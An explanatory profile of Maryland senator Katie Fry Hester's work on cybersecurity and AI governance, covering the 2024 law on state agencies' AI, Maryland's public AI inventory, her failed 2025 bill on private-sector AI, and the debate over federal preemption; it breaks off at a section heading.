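# Katie Fry Hester on State AI Governance and Federal Preemption

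## Hester's route from cybersecurity to AI policy

Katie Fry Hester, a Democrat, has represented District 9 in the Maryland Senate since January 2019. The district now covers parts of Howard and Montgomery counties. She sponsored Maryland's 2024 law on state agencies' use of artificial intelligence (AI), proposed rules for private companies in 2025, and has argued publicly against federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI. She came to AI policy through her work on cybersecurity and the upkeep of government computer systems.

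Hester has a degree in agricultural and biological engineering from Cornell University. Her campaign's *Meet Katie* describes a 20-year career building partnerships among governments, businesses and nonprofits before she ran for office.

In 2018 Hester won District 9, then a Republican district, unseating Senator Gail Bates by no more than about 1,000 votes. It was the only Senate seat Democrats took from Republicans that year. The legislature later redrew the district, removing its part of staunchly Republican Carroll County and adding part of Montgomery County, and in 2022 she won by 9,000 votes, according to Maryland Reporter's March 2026 profile, *A busy Senator, Katie Fry Hester, tackles energy, artificial intelligence*. She told the same outlet that she ran because of Donald Trump's rise in 2016 and wanted Maryland to have "strong state standing" if the federal government went "haywire,"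 a motive that predates her work on AI.

She ran for a third term in 2026 and was unopposed in the Democratic primary, receiving 12,153 votes (Maryland State Board of Elections, *Unofficial 2026 Gubernatorial Primary Election Results for State Senator*, 2026). Hester kept District 9 in November, since Democrats lost none of their Senate seats and gained one in Frederick County (Wood, *Democrats flip Frederick County district, defeating state Sen. Folden*, 2026).

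She calls herself a centrist and a moderate. Her opponents have disputed this. Maryland Matters' *Closely watched race pits incumbent Hester vs. 'future state Senator' Novotny* (2022) quoted a campaign email in which her Republican challenger, Reid Novotny, claimed she sided with the left in 98% of votes. Her technology bills better fit her own description. BillTrack50 (2022), a bill-tracking site, lists two Republicans among the seven sponsors of her local cybersecurity bill, including Steve Hershey, who became Senate minority leader the next year. However, this is evidence about only one policy area, and a fairly uncontroversial one.

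Since 2019 Hester has been Senate chair of the Joint Committee on Cybersecurity, Information Technology, and Biotechnology, which has one chair from each chamber of the legislature. In 2026 she also became chair of the Senate Rules Committee, which mostly decides whether bills filed late should get a hearing. Her influence on AI policy comes from the joint committee and the bills she files.

### The 2022 cybersecurity laws

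Maryland's governments suffered several cyberattacks before Hester's main cybersecurity package. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2022) on Senate Bill (SB) 812 describes the worst of them. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until someone pays, disabled Baltimore City's systems for weeks in 2019. Another ransomware attack hit the Baltimore County schools in November 2020, and a 2021 attack on the state health department delayed pandemic data.

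In 2021, a committee of the Maryland Cybersecurity Council, a state advisory body, studied cybersecurity in state and local government. It recommended centralizing control of cybersecurity and information technology (IT) in the Department of Information Technology (DoIT). Hester turned the recommendations into a set of bills, according to *Counties Support Groundbreaking Cybersecurity Package* (2022) by the Maryland Association of Counties (MACo).

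Her own argument for the package was mostly about old equipment. In *Sponsor Testimony for SB 811* (2022), she told a Senate committee that DoIT had surveyed 114 IT systems and that almost half of state agencies relied on "legacy" systems, which no longer met minimum security requirements or had support from their makers. She said restoring the health department to its condition before the attack would cost an estimated $50 million, and modernizing all of its IT would cost about $2 billion. The survey is stronger evidence than these cost figures, because a sponsor asking for money has every reason to pick large numbers and she did not show how anyone had reached the $2 billion.

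Of the three laws that came out of the session, SB 812 matters most for what followed on AI because it made the Secretary of Information Technology responsible for centralizing IT and cybersecurity policy across the executive branch. Agencies kept their own IT staff. The law also wrote into statute the Office of Security Management, a part of DoIT that Governor Larry Hogan had created by executive order in 2019, so a later governor could not abolish it without the legislature.

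The office received real powers over agencies:

- It sets standards for sorting state information into categories, and it can have a vulnerable system disconnected.
- It must see that every agency undergoes an outside security assessment at least once every two years.
- Agencies had to certify by June 30, 2023 that they met minimum standards. Where an agency had still not fixed its auditors' findings by July 1, 2024, the office had to bring it into compliance, for example by using administrative privileges on the agency's systems.

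SB 812 limits these powers to the executive branch and expressly excludes the legislature, the courts, the attorney general, the comptroller and the treasurer from DoIT's oversight of IT. Legislative staff expected the law to require 40 new employees and at least $17.3 million in its first year, $10 million of it for the assessments.

SB 754, the Local Cybersecurity Support Act, requires counties, school systems and local health departments to write cybersecurity response plans and assess their own preparedness. Local governments must also report attacks to the state. According to the Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2022) on the bill, if a local government failed to fix its auditors' findings by the 2024 deadline, DoIT's security office had to give it guidance but, unlike with a state agency, did not have to step in and secure compliance.

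The Modernize Maryland Act addressed the old systems themselves. Hester's version was SB 811, but its House companion, House Bill (HB) 1205, became law. The law created an independent oversight commission to advise on a schedule for replacing critical systems by the end of 2025 and all others by the end of 2030. DoIT had to hire contractors to develop a framework for technology investment and assess agencies' systems against it every two years. Each year, the department also had to evaluate new technologies for delivering public services.

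Hester testified that DoIT should buy modernization projects under its own authority, and she called faster purchasing "absolutely critical." The final law instead gave the expanded purchasing authority to the Department of General Services, according to the Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2022) on HB 1205. This left DoIT with control over standards but much less control over contracts.

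Route Fifty's *Maryland ramps up cybersecurity* (2022) reported that, alongside the laws, a budget surplus provided $200 million for cybersecurity and almost $334 million for IT projects. Hester put the total at $570 million and thought that, together with the three bills, it would get the state "a long ways" toward its goals.

Hester's cybersecurity work helped prepare Maryland for AI rules mainly by addressing who writes the rules and what software the state has, two questions that come up before a government can regulate its own software. SB 812 put DoIT in charge of policy. The enacted text, Maryland General Assembly's *State Government* (2022), requires each agency to report every year on the information systems and applications it uses, the data it holds and its cloud services. The state needed such a list. Hester counted 114 systems in her testimony, while the fiscal notes on her bills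 put the number at about 125. The two figures may rest on different definitions, but they suggest that nobody had a settled count.

Cybersecurity oversight only partly carries over to AI. An agency could report an application under the 2022 law without mentioning that it contained an AI model, or that the model helped decide who received a benefit. A cybersecurity assessment tests whether an intruder could get into a system, not whether the system treats people fairly when it works as designed. The 2024 Act had to address these gaps, but it could assign the work to a department that already set standards for the same agencies.

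### The 2023 study of AI

ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made AI a higher priority for state legislatures, and Hester's joint committee devoted most of its 2023 work between sessions to it. Hester was the committee's Senate chair, and Delegate Anne Kaiser was its House chair. Their report to legislative leaders, *Joint Committee on Cybersecurity, Information Technology, and Biotechnology 2023 Interim* (2023), describes three meetings.

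At the first, on June 21, professors from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County explained the history of AI and the basics of machine learning. Then the University of Maryland Center for Health and Homeland Security, a policy research group, presented its survey of what other governments were doing. The center found that states were taking four main approaches: creating a task force, restricting AI in particular industries, requiring oversight or assessments of AI systems, or giving citizens a right to sue over harm.

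Hester had worked on that research herself. Ben Yelin, a program director at the center, wrote in *Favorable with Amendments*, his testimony on her 2024 bill, that the center had spent the previous summer studying AI governance structures in other states with her (Yelin, 2024). She was already drawing practical points from it by August, when she moderated a session on AI for county officials. MACo's *The Robots Are Coming* records that she closed by listing what the legislature had to consider, starting with an inventory of the AI already in use across the state and how government buys it.

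On October 25 the committee heard from state agencies, academics and companies about education, consumer protection, work, elections and governance. The governance panel compared three states:

| State | Model | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | A 21-member working group with both advisory and regulatory authority | AI governance broadly |
| Colorado | A task force | Facial recognition |
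| Washington | A proposed Algorithmic Accountability Review Board | Automated decision systems that state agencies use |

Washington's was still a proposal, so the committee had no results from it. It was also the closest of the three to what Hester went on to sponsor, since it would have made agencies meet requirements for the systems they used. Yelin drew a similar contrast in his testimony, writing that many states had set up task forces and that her bill went "a step further." He was not a neutral judge, since his center had helped with the research behind the bill, but the difference is real because a task force can recommend that agencies vet their AI but cannot require it.

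At the last meeting, on November 29, DoIT and the consulting firm McKinsey told the committee that Maryland's government should begin laying the foundations for using AI responsibly. These included ethical guardrails, case-by-case judgments about the risk of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) and firm governance policies. Lawmakers asked DoIT for a timeline and a budget.

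The report that Hester and Kaiser sent in December summarizes all this testimony but does not recommend a bill or choose among the three states' models. Its effect is clearer in the legislation that followed. Yelin credited the research with identifying best practices in other states, and he said the 2024 bill included regular inventories of agencies' AI and a larger policy role for DoIT, both of which had come up in 2023. Like SB 812, the bill also wrote into statute a body that a governor had created by executive order, in this case the AI Subcabinet, which coordinates the state's use of AI.

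The 2023 inquiry is the clearest case of Hester leading an AI study within the legislature. The Maryland General Assembly's *Senator Katie Fry Hester* also lists her as a member, but not as chair, of the National Conference of State Legislatures' task force on AI, cybersecurity and privacy (since 2023) and the Southern Regional Education Board's commission on AI in education (since 2024). MCEA's *Senator Katie Fry Hester (D)* lists her as co-chair of the Senate Democratic Caucus's 21st-Century Economy work group, but the group covers the economy in general. She also sat on the steering committee of the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, a network of state lawmakers who compare and coordinate AI bills.

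### Public agencies, private companies and federal law

The witnesses in October 2023 discussed two different kinds of rule, often in the same session. Some of their proposals, such as inventories and purchasing rules, concern AI that the state itself uses. Others concern AI in the private sector. The panel on work, for example, told lawmakers that states had an opportunity to set minimum standards for industry.

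Maryland can regulate its own use of AI by requiring agencies to list their systems or by refusing to buy products that nobody has vetted. This affects companies that want to sell to the state. Rules for private companies also bind businesses that have no contract with Maryland, and the state needs a way to find and punish violations. These rules attract more opposition. Critics quoted in Government Technology's *Maryland Lawmakers to Weigh AI Regulation Bills in January* worried that regulation could stifle innovation and that companies could face a patchwork of state laws. Hester's 2024 bill on state agencies passed. Her 2025 attempt to restrict AI screening of job applicants did not, and the legislature approved a workgroup to study private-sector rules.

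The patchwork complaint leads to the question of whether the states or Congress should regulate. Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides state law, which is called federal preemption. Congress can preempt state law expressly in a statute. Courts can also find preemption that Congress did not state, most obviously where a company could not obey both laws, but also where a state law obstructs the purpose of a federal one or Congress has left no room for state rules on a subject.

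Congress can set a floor, which is a national minimum that states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. It can also preempt state rules without replacing them, by barring states from regulating something and passing no federal rules. Where Congress has not acted, states are generally free to legislate, and they have done so on AI. MACo counted at least 25 states that introduced AI bills in 2023 alone. In 2026, Hester complained that the Trump administration was trying to stop states from passing AI laws even though Washington had passed neither AI regulation nor a data privacy law.

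If an AI system rejects a Maryland resident's job application to a state agency, the 2024 Act and DoIT's policies govern the agency's use of that system. Applicants to private companies can get AI-specific protection only from laws that regulate those companies, and those are the laws a federal ban on state AI regulation would most directly threaten. Whether such a ban would also cover the rules for state agencies depends on how Congress words it.

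## Maryland's 2024 law on state agencies' use of AI

The Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2024 governs the AI that Maryland's executive agencies buy, build and use. Hester introduced it as SB 818 on February 2, 2024, according to the Maryland General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2024* (2024). Delegate Jazz Lewis sponsored the House companion, HB 1271. The act became Chapter 496 of that year's laws and took effect on July 1.

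In January 2024, Governor Wes Moore signed an executive order that called for an AI Subcabinet to develop and carry out an action plan for the state, according to Government Technology's *Maryland Submits AI Strategy Guide to General Assembly*. Hester's bill then made the Subcabinet permanent and gave every agency duties with deadlines.

In written testimony to a House committee on March 28, 2024, Hester said that AI had "immense potential" to serve the public and that the state had to manage its risks (Maryland General Assembly, *Testimony in Support of SB818*, 2024). She listed four components of the bill as introduced: a permanent Subcabinet, impact assessments of new high-risk products before agencies bought or developed them, an inventory of the state's AI, and rules for testing products before purchase. She argued that passing the bill would make Maryland a leader and set a standard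 for others.

She gave no example of a Maryland agency's AI harming anyone. She argued for setting rules early, which was reasonable at the time, since most agencies had told legislative staff that they did not use AI.

### Amendments and cost

The original bill was much stricter than the law. It required DoIT's policies to ensure that no agency's use of AI was high-risk, which the bill defined as likely to cause unlawful discrimination or to harm someone's health, safety or well-being. Taken literally, this could have prevented agencies from using AI in many decisions about benefits or policing. Agencies would also have had to assess the likely impact of any AI system before using it. An early Maryland General Assembly analysis of the House companion describes the same requirements.

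The Senate limited the inventories and impact assessments to AI that affects people's rights or safety, changed their timing and exempted universities' academic and research uses. Hester told the House committee that these changes "dramatically" reduced the estimated cost. Further amendments delayed the first impact assessments from February 2025, the date in the original bill, to the end of 2026.

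The most important requirement dropped from the bill was that agencies assess high-risk systems before using them. Under the final Act, an agency can buy a high-risk system first and assess it by a deadline. DoIT later restored the requirement through its own policy, but a future secretary could remove it without asking the legislature.

The Maryland Department of Legislative Services estimated that an amended version of the bill would cost the state's general fund at least $1.8 million in its first year. Of that, $1.5 million would go to consultants and most of the rest to an AI expert, a graduate student and a procurement officer. Several agencies had told the analysts that they lacked the expertise to do the inventories and assessments themselves and expected DoIT to do them. State salaries were too low for DoIT to hire regular staff with advanced AI skills.

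Universities faced separate costs, probably more than $1 million a year in total. The University of Maryland, College Park expected to spend $300,000 a year, while the University of Maryland Global Campus thought its costs could reach millions. The analysts could not verify any of these figures. DoIT's costs also depended on how many systems would need an assessment, which nobody would know until the inventories were complete.

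### What the Act requires

Most of the duties apply only to high-risk AI. The current state code, which the legal website FindLaw publishes, defines this as AI that is a risk to individuals or communities, and leaves the details to regulations that DoIT writes in consultation with the Subcabinet. The definition always includes:

- **Rights-impacting AI**, whose output serves as a basis for a decision or action that is significantly likely to affect civil rights, civil liberties, equal opportunities, access to critical resources, or privacy.
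- **Safety-impacting AI**, which has the potential to significantly affect human life, well-being or critical infrastructure.

The output only has to be *a* basis for the decision, so software that ranks applications for a caseworker can count even if the caseworker always makes the final decision.

**Inventories.** Since December 1, 2024, agencies have had to make a yearly inventory of the data they need for their operations or must collect by law, including when they use it in AI. A separate inventory of high-risk AI systems was due on December 1, 2025, and "regularly thereafter," according to FindLaw's *Maryland Code, State Finance and Procurement § 3.5-803* (2025). Each entry must contain:

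- the system's name
- its vendor, if it has one
- its capabilities
- its purpose and intended uses
- whether the agency assessed its impact before deployment
- whether it makes high-risk decisions independently or only informs them
- a summary of its latest impact assessment.

DoIT must publish a combined statewide inventory but leave out details that would probably compromise a system's security. The governor, legislators and law enforcement can request those details.

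Agencies must complete impact assessments of high-risk systems by the end of 2026 if the systems were bought on or after February 1, 2026, and by July 1, 2027 if they were bought earlier. They must repeat the assessments as often as the Subcabinet decides. The Act leaves DoIT to specify in regulations what an assessment must examine.

DoIT had to adopt policies on high-risk AI by December 1, 2024, and publish them within 45 days of adoption, according to FindLaw (2025). The policies must now provide "adequate guardrails" for state agencies' AI rather than keep high-risk AI out of government. Since July 1, 2025, agencies may buy or deploy a new AI system only if it complies with the policies (FindLaw's *Maryland Code, State Finance and Procurement § 3.5-805* (2025)). This requirement covers AI of any risk level, but not systems that agencies were already using.

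**Notice and opting out.** If DoIT learns that a high-risk system may have harmed people, its policies must require it to notify those it determines the system harmed and advise them on their options for opting out. This protection is limited because someone has to notice the harm and report it, and because the Act does not create a right to opt out. If an agency offers no alternative to the software, DoIT has no options to tell people about.

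**Trial purchases.** The Act also lets agencies run a competition for a small pilot before they commit to a full contract. The head of the agency and the Secretary of Information Technology must approve it. The agency must show that it has, or can get, the staff and technology to manage the trial, and must give DoIT regular updates. The vendor may then bid on the full contract. An earlier version exempted trials worth less than $1 million from approval by the Board of Public Works, which controls state procurement. The final list of amended sections in the Maryland General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2024* (2024) omits the section that contained this exemption, so legislators probably removed it.

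The Secretary of Information Technology chairs the AI Subcabinet. Its other members include the secretaries of budget, general services, labor and commerce, the homeland security director, the state's privacy, data and information security chiefs, and the governor's senior adviser on responsible AI. The Subcabinet oversees the inventories, the monitoring of high-risk AI and compliance with state policy. It must also promote AI by identifying uses for it, training staff and supporting pilots. The law reserves no seat for a legislator or a member of the public, so the people who oversee the agencies' AI are largely the people who run those agencies. The governor must give the Subcabinet "sufficient resources," according to FindLaw's *Maryland Code, State Finance and Procurement § 3.5-806* (2025). The bill had a clause suggesting up to $3 million a year, but it is not in the code.

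**Exemptions.** The Act does not apply to the legislature or the courts. The Attorney General, Comptroller and Treasurer are also exempt but had to establish "functionally compatible" policies by June 1, 2025 (Counsel Stack's *Md. Code Ann., State Finance and Procurement § 3.5-802* (2026)). Public universities and Baltimore City Community College must follow the Act except where they use AI solely for research or academic purposes. They also had to write compatible policies for those uses, and they must report their high-risk systems to DoIT every September.

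### An example: software that screens benefit claims

Suppose that in March 2026 the Department of Human Services decides to buy a tool that reads benefit applications and flags those that look ineligible.

The department first sends DoIT a request explaining the tool's purpose, expected value, measures of success and likely risk. Maryland DoIT's *The State of Maryland’s Responsible AI Policy Implementation Guidance* (2025) lists software that decides eligibility for Medicaid or housing assistance as high-risk. This tool only flags applications, but caseworkers would use its output as a basis for decisions about benefits. The tool would also process personal and financial records, which DoIT classifies as confidential.

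The department then has to complete impact and privacy assessments before it deploys the tool, and plan for bias testing, monitoring and human oversight. DoIT might ask for a trial first. If the department skips the process, the bar on purchasing should prevent the sale.

If DoIT approves the tool and the department signs the contract in July 2026, the statutory deadline for the impact assessment is December 31, 2026, although the department should already have completed one under DoIT's policy. If the department had bought the tool in January 2026, the statutory deadline would have been July 1, 2027.

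The tool goes live in September, and the department adds it to the inventory. DoIT compiles the public version once a year, so residents might not see the entry for months. DoIT's guidance calls for reassessment at least annually, so the department should assess the tool again by September 2027.

If the tool wrongly flags many people with irregular incomes, the department should report this to DoIT, which must ensure that the affected people receive notice and advice. However, the Act does not require the department to tell each applicant that software screened their claim, so the people best placed to report a mistake may not know that AI was involved.

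Maryland already has something close to this tool. The State of Maryland's *Systems and Software in Use*, a list of about 60 AI products, includes custom software that classifies and analyzes documents people submit for benefits programs. The list gives the software's vendor as "TBD," and the state's separate inventory of AI uses does not include it under the same name.

### What agencies have done since

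DoIT and the Subcabinet have produced most of what the Act asked of them, often late.

| Requirement | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DoIT's AI policies | December 1, 2024 | Issued May 23, 2025 |
| Subcabinet's study roadmap | December 1, 2024 | Published in January 2025 |
| Agencies' inventories of high-risk AI | December 1, 2025 | A statewide list is online, without risk levels |
| Subcabinet's report on its own structure | December 1, 2025 | Dated December 2, 2025 |
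| Impact assessments of newer systems | December 31, 2026 | Not yet due in early December 2026 |
| Impact assessments of older systems | July 1, 2027 | Not yet due |

In May 2024 Maryland DoIT (2024) issued interim guidance on generative AI and promised a broader policy later that year. The full policy came almost six months after the legal deadline, leaving agencies about five weeks before the purchasing bar took effect and the Attorney General, Comptroller and Treasurer nine days to adopt compatible policies. Around the time of the roadmap, StateScoop reported that Maryland's AI enablement team had three people and was still defining its charter.

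Maryland DoIT's *The State of Maryland's Responsible AI Policy* (2025) is stricter than the Act in some ways. It sorts AI into four risk levels and bans the highest. Agencies may not use AI for covert real-time facial recognition, emotion analysis, social scoring or psychological manipulation. The policy also treats any system that handles confidential or restricted data as high-risk, so even a tool that summarizes meetings could qualify if the meetings covered patients' records. DoIT wrote these rules and can loosen them, because none of them is in the Act.

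The Maryland Governor's AI Subcabinet's *2025 Maryland AI Enablement Strategy & AI Study Roadmap* (2025) set out plans to improve governance and data, encourage experiments, train staff and study AI's effects in areas such as schools, health care and cybersecurity. Conduit Street's *AI Strategy & Study Roadmap Submitted to the Maryland General Assembly* (2025) counted 12 study areas. More than a year later, agencies were still submitting their findings, according to the Maryland General Assembly's *Analysis of the FY 2027 Maryland Executive Budget* (2026). The governor's office was to decide how to use the findings as "internal strategy," so the legislature has no guarantee of seeing them. The Act required a plan for the studies but not publication of the results.

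#### The public inventory

The State of Maryland's *Maryland AI Use Cases* has about 130 entries under 52 agency headings. Most describe ordinary office work. More than 20 agencies report, in an identical sentence, that they use Google's Gemini for drafting, summarizing and research. MeriTalk reported that the state's wider rollout of Gemini gave almost 43,000 employees in 59 agencies access to it.

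A few entries could matter more to residents. The Commission on Civil Rights intends to use AI to handle incoming complaints, a state veterans' home plans to analyze financial and operational data with hospice software, and the state prosecutor uses a tool to find unusual transactions in fraud investigations.

The inventory is little help in judging any of these, because it gives only a system's name, a title and a short description. It does not show the risk level, whether the system makes decisions or whether anyone has assessed it. Agencies must give DoIT most of this information for high-risk systems, but the Act does not specify which fields the public version must include.

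The data also has obvious errors. The entry for Zoom's meeting assistant, which the agency uses to transcribe public meetings, is titled "Predictive Healthcare Analytics." The Military Department's entry for Grammarly, which it uses for emails, is titled "Legacy Code Modernization." One Department of Health entry is a user's request to turn off Gmail's AI features. The titles seem to be in the wrong rows, and apparently no one checked the list before publishing it.

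The count of 130 is therefore a poor measure of risk. It includes many harmless tools and some that agencies only plan to use, and it may miss others. Maryland DoIT's *AI Inventory* explains that systems are added to the list through an annual software inventory and through requests to buy or develop AI products. But agencies often get AI through updates to software they already have. Maryland DoIT's *Request Software or Technology* tells agencies that they may use new AI features in approved software as long as they follow the AI policy. A feature could then spread through an agency well before the next inventory.

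It is also unclear how many impact assessments agencies have completed, because the inventory, the budget analysis and the Subcabinet's report do not give a number. The Act's first assessment deadline is at the end of December 2026, but DoIT's policy has required assessments before deployment since May 2025. A count would show whether agencies follow that policy.

#### The Subcabinet's review of itself

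The Act required the Subcabinet to assess whether it was adequate and whether it should become a department or an independent agency. Maryland DoIT's *Sufficiency of the Governor’s Artificial Intelligence Subcabinet and Evaluation of Potential Transition* (2025) is a short letter from Katie Savage, who was Secretary of Information Technology and the Subcabinet's chair. It concludes that the existing structure is "sufficient and effective" and advises against a change.

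The practical argument is sensible, because DoIT already has the security, privacy and technical staff that a new agency would have to hire. But the letter contains no evidence of results, such as the number of systems reviewed or rejected. Savage also chaired the body she was judging, and her department would have lost authority if she had reached a different conclusion.

### Enforcement beyond the purchasing bar

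The Act has little enforcement beyond the purchasing bar. It sets no penalty for an agency that files a poor inventory or skips an assessment, requires no outside audits, and gives residents no right to sue. DoIT's policy adds no penalties either.

Older law gives DoIT a general duty to enforce the state's IT policies, and the Subcabinet oversees compliance. Neither role is as specific as the duty to intervene that the 2022 cybersecurity law gave DoIT's security office.

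Even the bar on purchases depends on how firmly DoIT uses it. The department can withhold approval or attach conditions, but on its website it describes the review process as taking "an advisory approach." Agencies are the first to judge how risky their systems are. DoIT's policy requires an agency to stop using a system that turns out to pose an unacceptable risk, but the agency's head can grant an exception after a review and then inform the Subcabinet.

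The 2022 law's record suggests that deadlines alone will not be enough. The second round of its outside security assessments was due in 2024, but DoIT postponed it until spring 2026 because of contract and cost problems, according to the legislature's budget analysts. The department's annual cybersecurity report, due at the end of December 2025, was still missing on February 21, 2026. DoIT also had 21 positions it had never filled, 16 of them in the program that includes its AI work.

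The legislature can still apply pressure through the budget. The governor's proposed budget for fiscal 2027 included $2.1 million for AI innovation, and the analysts recommended that lawmakers ask DoIT for a progress report covering costs, timelines and how to measure success. They did not recommend asking how many high-risk systems the state has or how many of them agencies have assessed.

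## The multistate lawmakers' group and Hester's bills on private companies' AI

Hester's 2024 Act affects private companies only when they sell AI to the state. In 2025 she tried to regulate their AI directly, with a bill that drew on her work in the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group.

The group's members say they began working together in 2022, and Hester joined its steering committee in about early 2023. By October 2024 the group had more than 200 state lawmakers from over 45 states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a think tank that coordinated it. Some meetings were open to outside experts, and others only to lawmakers and their staff.

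The group was bipartisan, but Democrats held seven of the eleven seats on the steering committee, which decided the topics and agenda. James Maroney, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, chaired the committee. The other four members were three Republicans and an official from California's privacy agency.

In December 2024, 62 lawmakers from 32 states signed an open letter, which the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published. They expected Congress to do little and agreed on three principles:

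- Strong consumer data privacy laws should be the basis of state AI policy.
- People have a right to know when AI is making a consequential decision about their lives.
- Humans must be able to oversee systems that make important decisions or manage critical infrastructure.

The signatories planned to release model bills by early January but said that one member's model would not carry the others' endorsement. Four signatories were from Maryland, and three of them, Hester and Senators Dawn Gile and Sara Love, sponsored the private-sector bill a few weeks later.

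The Future of Privacy Forum stopped supporting the group on February 25, 2025, two days before that bill's hearing. Its chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, wrote that opponents of state AI laws had spread inaccurate claims about the forum. He denied that it was importing European-style regulation, that government grants had paid for its work with the group, or that it had helped write a Texas AI bill. He withdrew the forum's support anyway because he did not want misperceptions about the group to damage the forum's reputation for neutrality. His statement did not name another organization to take over. The lawmakers kept working together, and in May, members campaigned against the proposed federal moratorium.

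### SB 936

Hester introduced SB 936, which covered AI that companies use for consequential decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing, on February 3, 2025. The bill defined a high-risk system as one "specifically intended" to make such a decision autonomously or to be a substantial factor in making it. This was narrower than the 2024 Act's definition, under which an agency's system can be high-risk even if its output is only one basis for a decision.

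From February 1, 2026, the bill would have required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. If the Attorney General sued a company that had met the bill's other requirements, the court would presume the company had used reasonable care unless the state proved otherwise.

The Maryland Department of Legislative Services summarized those requirements. A developer had to tell its customers what a system was for and what its known limitations were, and give them the information they needed for an impact assessment. The deployer's duties were heavier:

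- maintain a risk management policy for the system
- complete an impact assessment before using it, and another at least 90 days before a significant update
- notify people that the system would help make a consequential decision about them
- after an adverse decision, let the person correct wrong data and appeal to a human.

The bill set fines of up to $1,000 per violation, or $1,000 to $10,000 for a willful one. The Attorney General could first give a company 45 days to fix the problem. Consumers could sue deployers, but only after filing a discrimination complaint under existing law and waiting 180 days. The bill exempted insurers that the state already supervises, along with some health care companies.

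The Attorney General's office thought it might need 11 more employees, at a cost of up to $1.4 million in the first year. Legislative analysts were not convinced, because nobody knew how many complaints would come in.

#### An example: a rejected job applicant

Suppose the bill had passed as introduced, and a logistics company in Howard County now uses software to score résumés for a manager's job. The vendor has given the company a statement of the software's uses and limitations. The company has completed its impact assessment and notifies applicants that it is using the software.

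One applicant took two years off to care for a child. The software gives her a low score because of the gap, and the company rejects her on March 2, 2026. The company must tell her how to correct her data and how to appeal. Correction would not help her because the gap is real, but a person reviewing her appeal could decide that the gap does not matter.

If she suspects that the software puts women at a disadvantage, she can file a complaint with a civil rights agency. If she files on April 1, the bill lets her sue the company starting September 28, and she has until March 2, 2028, to do so. She cannot use the bill to sue the vendor.

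However, the company might be able to avoid all of this. If a recruiter reads the 20 highest-scoring résumés and makes the final choice, and the vendor's manual describes the software as an aid to human judgment, the company could argue that nobody specifically intended the software to make the decision. The bill also exempted AI that performs a "preparatory task," which could include a first round of scoring.

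### Hester's case for the bill

In *Testimony in Support of SB936* (2025), Hester relied on two cases from outside Maryland. Michigan's MiDAS system had falsely accused more than 34,000 people of unemployment fraud, and Amazon had abandoned a recruiting tool that discriminated against women.

She took the Michigan case from an article in *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine. Her figure of almost $100 million in damages was an estimate, not a sum that Michigan had paid. The case is also a poor fit for SB 936. MiDAS belonged to a state agency, and the bill covered people "doing business" in Maryland, so it might have applied to the vendor of such a system but probably not to the agency using it. The 2024 Act would apply to a Maryland version of MiDAS.

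Amazon's tool is much closer to what the bill covered. Outsiders may never hear of a biased tool that a company keeps using, so Amazon's decision to drop its tool without a law like SB 936 is little evidence of what other companies do. Consumer Reports (2025) argued to the committee that a developer can usually keep a failure quiet, whereas everyone notices when a toaster explodes. Its example was a résumé screener that had identified being named Jared and having played high school lacrosse as the best predictors of job performance.

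Hester told the committee that her bill most closely followed Virginia's. She also admitted that it had "loopholes that would allow industry to not comply with large portions of it," and asked the senators to consider advocacy groups' amendments. Such an admission is unusual for a sponsor and suggests that she filed the Virginia text as a starting point for negotiation.

### Objections from both sides

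The witness list for the February 27, 2025 hearing, Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup* (2025), has 13 entries in favor of the bill with amendments and eight against it. Only two people besides Hester supported the bill without amendments, and neither gave testimony. The 13 did not all want the same amendments, since they included labor unions and consumer groups but also insurers and the Maryland Tech Council.

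TechNet (2025), a network of technology executives, opposed the bill and asked for dozens of changes. It argued that long disclosures would confuse consumers, expose trade secrets and help foreign adversaries. It wanted a federal framework with the same rules everywhere, and thought a workgroup was the best first step for a state.

The Maryland Chamber of Commerce (2025) warned that constant notices would cause "disclosure fatigue" and that people would stop reading them. It also called the timeline unrealistic, with some justification, because the bill would have become law on October 1, 2025, giving companies four months to comply. But the Chamber got some details wrong. It told senators that developers would have to notify consumers, but the bill gave that duty to deployers. It also said that consumers could sue if the Attorney General ignored them for 180 days, but the waiting period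 ran from an ordinary discrimination complaint.

Consumer Reports and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, thought the bill was too weak. They supported amendments that Hester brought to the hearing.

| Issue | SB 936 as introduced | TechNet | Hester's amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI | Must be "specifically intended" for consequential decisions | Cover fewer financial decisions | Remove the intent test and several exemptions |
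| Discrimination | Companies must use reasonable care to prevent it | Count only violations of existing anti-discrimination law | Remove the reasonable-care standard |
| Time to fix violations | 45 days, if the Attorney General allows it | 90 days in every case | Offer it only in the first year |
| Secrecy | Developers can withhold trade secrets and other confidential information | Give deployers the same protection | Protect only trade secrets, with conditions |
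| Consumer lawsuits | Consumers can sue deployers | Remove | Keep |

Advocates objected to "reasonable care," the bill's central duty. EPIC's *(Maryland) S.B. 936* explains that civil rights law already bans discrimination, however careful an employer was. A company that met the new standard could argue that it should not be liable, and judges might start interpreting the older laws less strictly.

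EPIC's best evidence was about definitions. New York City requires employers to publish bias audits of hiring software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Researchers checked 391 employers and found the required audits or notices from fewer than 20. Some of the others may not have used such software, so the figure does not measure how many broke the law. A regulator could not tell from the outside which employers had broken the law, and Hester's original text would have created the same problem in Maryland.

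The Attorney General could refuse to give companies a chance to fix a violation, which is what TechNet disliked about the provision. EPIC was less convincing when it warned that companies could put off complying indefinitely because they would always get this chance.

The committee never voted on the bill or the amendments. The official record, the Maryland General Assembly's *Consumer Protection* (2025), ends with the bill's referral to the Finance Committee.

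Hester's testimony listed Virginia's bill as "passed." The legislature had passed it, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it in March 2025. Hester had also pointed to Colorado's 2024 law, but in August 2025 the state's legislature postponed it until the middle of 2026. Maryland lawmakers therefore still had no evidence of how such a law worked when they returned to Annapolis in January 2026.

### The workgroup that followed

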